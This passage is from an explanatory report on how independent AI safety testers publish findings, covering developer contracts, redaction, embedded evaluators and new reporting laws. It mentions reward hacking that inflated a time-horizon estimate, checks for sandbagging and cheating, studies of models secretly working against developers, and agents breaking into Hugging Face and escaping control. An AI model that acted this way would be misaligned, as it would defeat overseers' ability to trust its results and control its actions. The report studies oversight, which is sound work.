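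The contracts count snapshots as unreleased models. When testing works and OpenAI fixes a flaw before launch, the faulty snapshot never becomes public, so testers need OpenAI's permission to publish the evidence. If the flaw remains at launch, they can find it again in the public version and publish it freely. In one excerpt, the restriction ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people will be using the model.

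The Future of Life Institute recorded the publication terms of several developers in 2025.

| Developer | When testers may publish | How else findings reach the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | After company review and possible redaction | The company's own summary |
| OpenAI | Tests before release: after review and approval. Independent tests of the released model: without approval | A summary that testers check for accuracy, and agreed excerpts; OpenAI has the final say over the system card |
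| Google DeepMind | No right to publish recorded | Company staff rate how serious the findings are and write the reports |
| xAI | After company review and possible redaction | Not recorded |
| Z.ai | Without approval, once the model is out | Not recorded |

Z.ai's terms look the most generous, but the one tester it named is an academy under China's industry ministry, which may have its own reasons to keep quiet. Google DeepMind and xAI didn't name their testers, so readers don't know whom to ask for a second account.

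Testers can correct factual errors in OpenAI's summary, but the company has the final say over its system cards. This matters because an accurate summary can still leave out that the testers ran short of time or expected to find more flaws.

Outside researchers also can't repeat many tests, for reasons that have little to do with contracts. Developers withhold the details of attacks, and many results concern a model snapshot that only the developer still has.

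Fuller reports would help with the second problem. In May 2026 OpenAI recommended that outside evaluators state exactly which model, settings, tools and safeguards they tested, and how they checked for misleading results. It gave the example of GPT-5.4. METR first put the model's time horizon, the length of tasks it can handle, at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. However, evaluators may still leave out details for security or confidentiality, which is a large exception.

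### AISI's view in OpenAI's words

In its September 2025 account of the work on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that, in AISI's view, the safeguards "were substantially strengthened over the course of the collaboration". AISI did not write that the safeguards had improved when it published its own statement, which refers readers to the companies' accounts.

AISI probably held the view that OpenAI attributed to it, since it would be unlikely to send readers to a page that misrepresented its opinion. But OpenAI's paraphrase is much less informative than a report from AISI would be. "Substantially" could mean that AISI needed ten times as long to break the safeguards, or only that its best attacks had stopped working. AISI might also have warned that it expected to find more attacks, as it did the following year with GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI was describing the whole moderation system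 over several months, the sentence doesn't confirm that any particular patch worked.

Testers' own reports have revealed disagreements and errors that a paraphrase could easily have left out. For example, METR's reviews revealed its disagreement with OpenAI over the gpt-oss criteria and the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey.

A first-hand statement can still be too vague to check, as the AISI director's claim about critical vulnerabilities is. The developer and the institute also both benefit from reports of successful cooperation, which make the developer look responsible and the institute look useful. Agreement between their accounts is more convincing if the institute's account also includes something the developer would have preferred to leave out.

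### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some things private. A published jailbreak can help attackers until the developer fixes it, and perhaps afterwards if it also works on a competitor's model. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues some of its safety information would help malicious actors, and that other details, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive.

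Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once, to keep them from taking secrets to a rival. The ban would prevent some leaks but make experienced evaluators scarcer.

METR has had to submit its work for review, and it defends the practice. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it is very reasonable for a developer to check a report for accidental leaks and valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence. Developers would probably tell a tester less if it couldn't keep those details confidential.

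These arguments justify hiding how an attack works, but they are much weaker for dates, counts and retest results. In a hypothetical case, a developer could publish that AISI reported an attack on a snapshot on 3 June, that engineers retrained a classifier by 10 June, and that AISI then succeeded in 1 of 50 attempts on the launch candidate. An attacker would learn very little from this, but a reader could check each entry against AISI's own account.

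If the report is too sensitive to release at launch, the testers could publish a cryptographic hash of it on the day they file it. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing a single letter of the text produces a different code. When the testers release the report, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the report existed on the earlier date and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its findings are correct.

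Secrecy is harder to work around when the secret information is the evidence an outsider needs. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. For example, a developer may not want competitors to know how it trained a model to be honest, but outsiders can't judge whether the training was likely to work without knowing that.

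One partial solution is to let an outsider see what the public can't. METR (2025) read both the full and the redacted drafts of Anthropic's sabotage report and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. It also had access to a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and interviewed key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on such evidence. Readers still have to trust METR, but they don't have to rely on Anthropic alone.

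### What testers stand to gain or lose

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. The company says compensation never depends on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings, but a tester may still hope for another contract. Google DeepMind also pays its testers.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has closer ties to the lab than most evaluators do. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, and called for protection from retaliation.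 More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by October 2026.

A tester that takes no money from a developer can still depend on the developer for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

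The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research have described their investigation at OpenAI's offices after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Their researchers had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted some information, and the researchers changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments.

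They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they had not wanted to deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This shows that even reputable testers think about how a developer will react, though it doesn't mean that they concealed anything serious.

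Testers also have an incentive to report alarming results, which attract attention and perhaps funding, while a finding that a patch works rarely makes the news. Readers therefore have reason to scrutinize alarming findings as well as reassuring ones.

### METR's GPT-5 report

An outside tester may measure the wrong thing without knowing it. For example, the model may deliberately underperform, or the developer may have trained its written reasoning to look harmless. METR tried to address this basic weakness of outside testing when it evaluated GPT-5.

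METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. METR then asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading.

This supports the first of the four claims by giving readers more reason to trust what the tester found. Testers could extend the method to fixes by asking a developer to confirm in writing that the launch version contained a particular patch and that the testers had tested that same version. A false answer to a specific question would be harder to excuse than a vague sentence in a system card.

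But readers can't examine the assurances themselves. Lucas Sato of METR listed what the organisation had removed from the public report, including details and specific wording from the checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said that the removals didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone. METR also had to take some of OpenAI's answers on trust. According to Charnock and colleagues, this problem is common, and the information that evaluators receive is limited and often unverifiable.

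The practice continues only because the companies agree to it. OpenAI answered similar questions for GPT-5.6 Sol the following year. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Retests and published recommendations

Testers can check whether a fix works by attacking the public model. OpenAI's terms allow them to publish such results without its approval. The original testers are best placed to do this because they know the attack. They can also repeat it months later, in case an update has undone the fix.

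A retest of the public model shows how well it resists an attack now, but not whether the flaw existed before launch or whether the developer fixed it because of the testers. Testers without special arrangements also face account bans and ordinary usage limits. They can't switch off one safeguard to see whether another would have held, so a failed attack may be evidence about the product as a whole rather than about the patch.

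Published lists of testers' recommendations and the developer's responses are better evidence of what prompted a change. OpenAI published one for gpt-oss, and METR published its own, so readers could compare the two. Such lists work best for advice about experiments, which developers can usually describe without helping an attacker. For jailbreaks, developers could still publish a number, general category, date and outcome for each report, though no general rule requires this.

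### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, with access to its internal systems and staff. They could see whether engineers knew about a flaw before the testers reported it, and whether a fix was already scheduled. Embedding evaluators is therefore the most promising way for outsiders to check whether a test prompted a change.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised that external evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

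Ten days later, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto publication, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

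Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Those in the middle of its three tiers can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need approval to publish.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but less power. Bank examiners represent an authority that can give orders, whereas METR can only publish what it finds, and Anthropic could decide not to renew the arrangement.

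On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The details below come mainly from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; conversations with approved staff |
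| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than METR proposed; a second assessment still depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

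Critics objected that this was far from the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI could in many cases approve individual members of the research teams. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no agreed standards yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them.

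The missing messages matter for checking what prompted a fix, because engineers are likely to discuss a flaw among themselves before anyone reports it formally. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is useful because readers will at least know that something is missing.

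None of the first four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A second assessment by Transluce, intended for early 2027, would come closest because it would include information on how test results influence release decisions. When it was announced, the two organisations had only stated their intention to carry it out. If it goes ahead and Transluce can publish what it learns, it could provide the evidence that is hardest to get from a system card.

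### Reporting duties

Legal duties would be more dependable than voluntary arrangements, but the existing ones cover only parts of the problem.

| Rule | What it adds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions | In use by companies that have signed it |
| California's SB 53 | A public report on each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part | In force since January 2026 |
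| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' frontier AI law | Third-party safety audits | Passed in 2026 |

The EU code could help establish that a flaw existed, because it makes a qualified outsider more likely to have looked for one. It is less helpful for establishing how thorough the test was, because it asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues think that black-box access with minimal information may satisfy its lowest standard. Companies send their full reports on each model to the European Commission's AI Office and not to the public, so officials may be able to check claims that readers have to take on trust.

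California's law requires developers to disclose whether outsiders helped assess a model's catastrophic risks, but not to list the outsiders' findings or say which fix addressed each one. New York's incident reports may reveal flaws that caused harm or nearly did, but a flaw that testers catch before launch may never lead to an incident.

The Illinois law is the first in the United States to require third-party safety auditors, according to a California State Senate press release. An auditor with access to internal records could confirm that a company made a change and retested it. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors examine and how much they publish.

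Other states may not follow. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that New York legislator Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI has publicly supported independent assessment, but a company can do that and still oppose a law that would let someone else set the terms of its audits.

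Courts can also force a company to hand over records. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, partly over allegedly misleading statements about safety. His office had subpoenaed the company in October. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that these were self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

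OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the incident. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, lawyers could request dated messages and test results that would show what OpenAI's staff knew and when. The public would see them only if they became part of the open court record.
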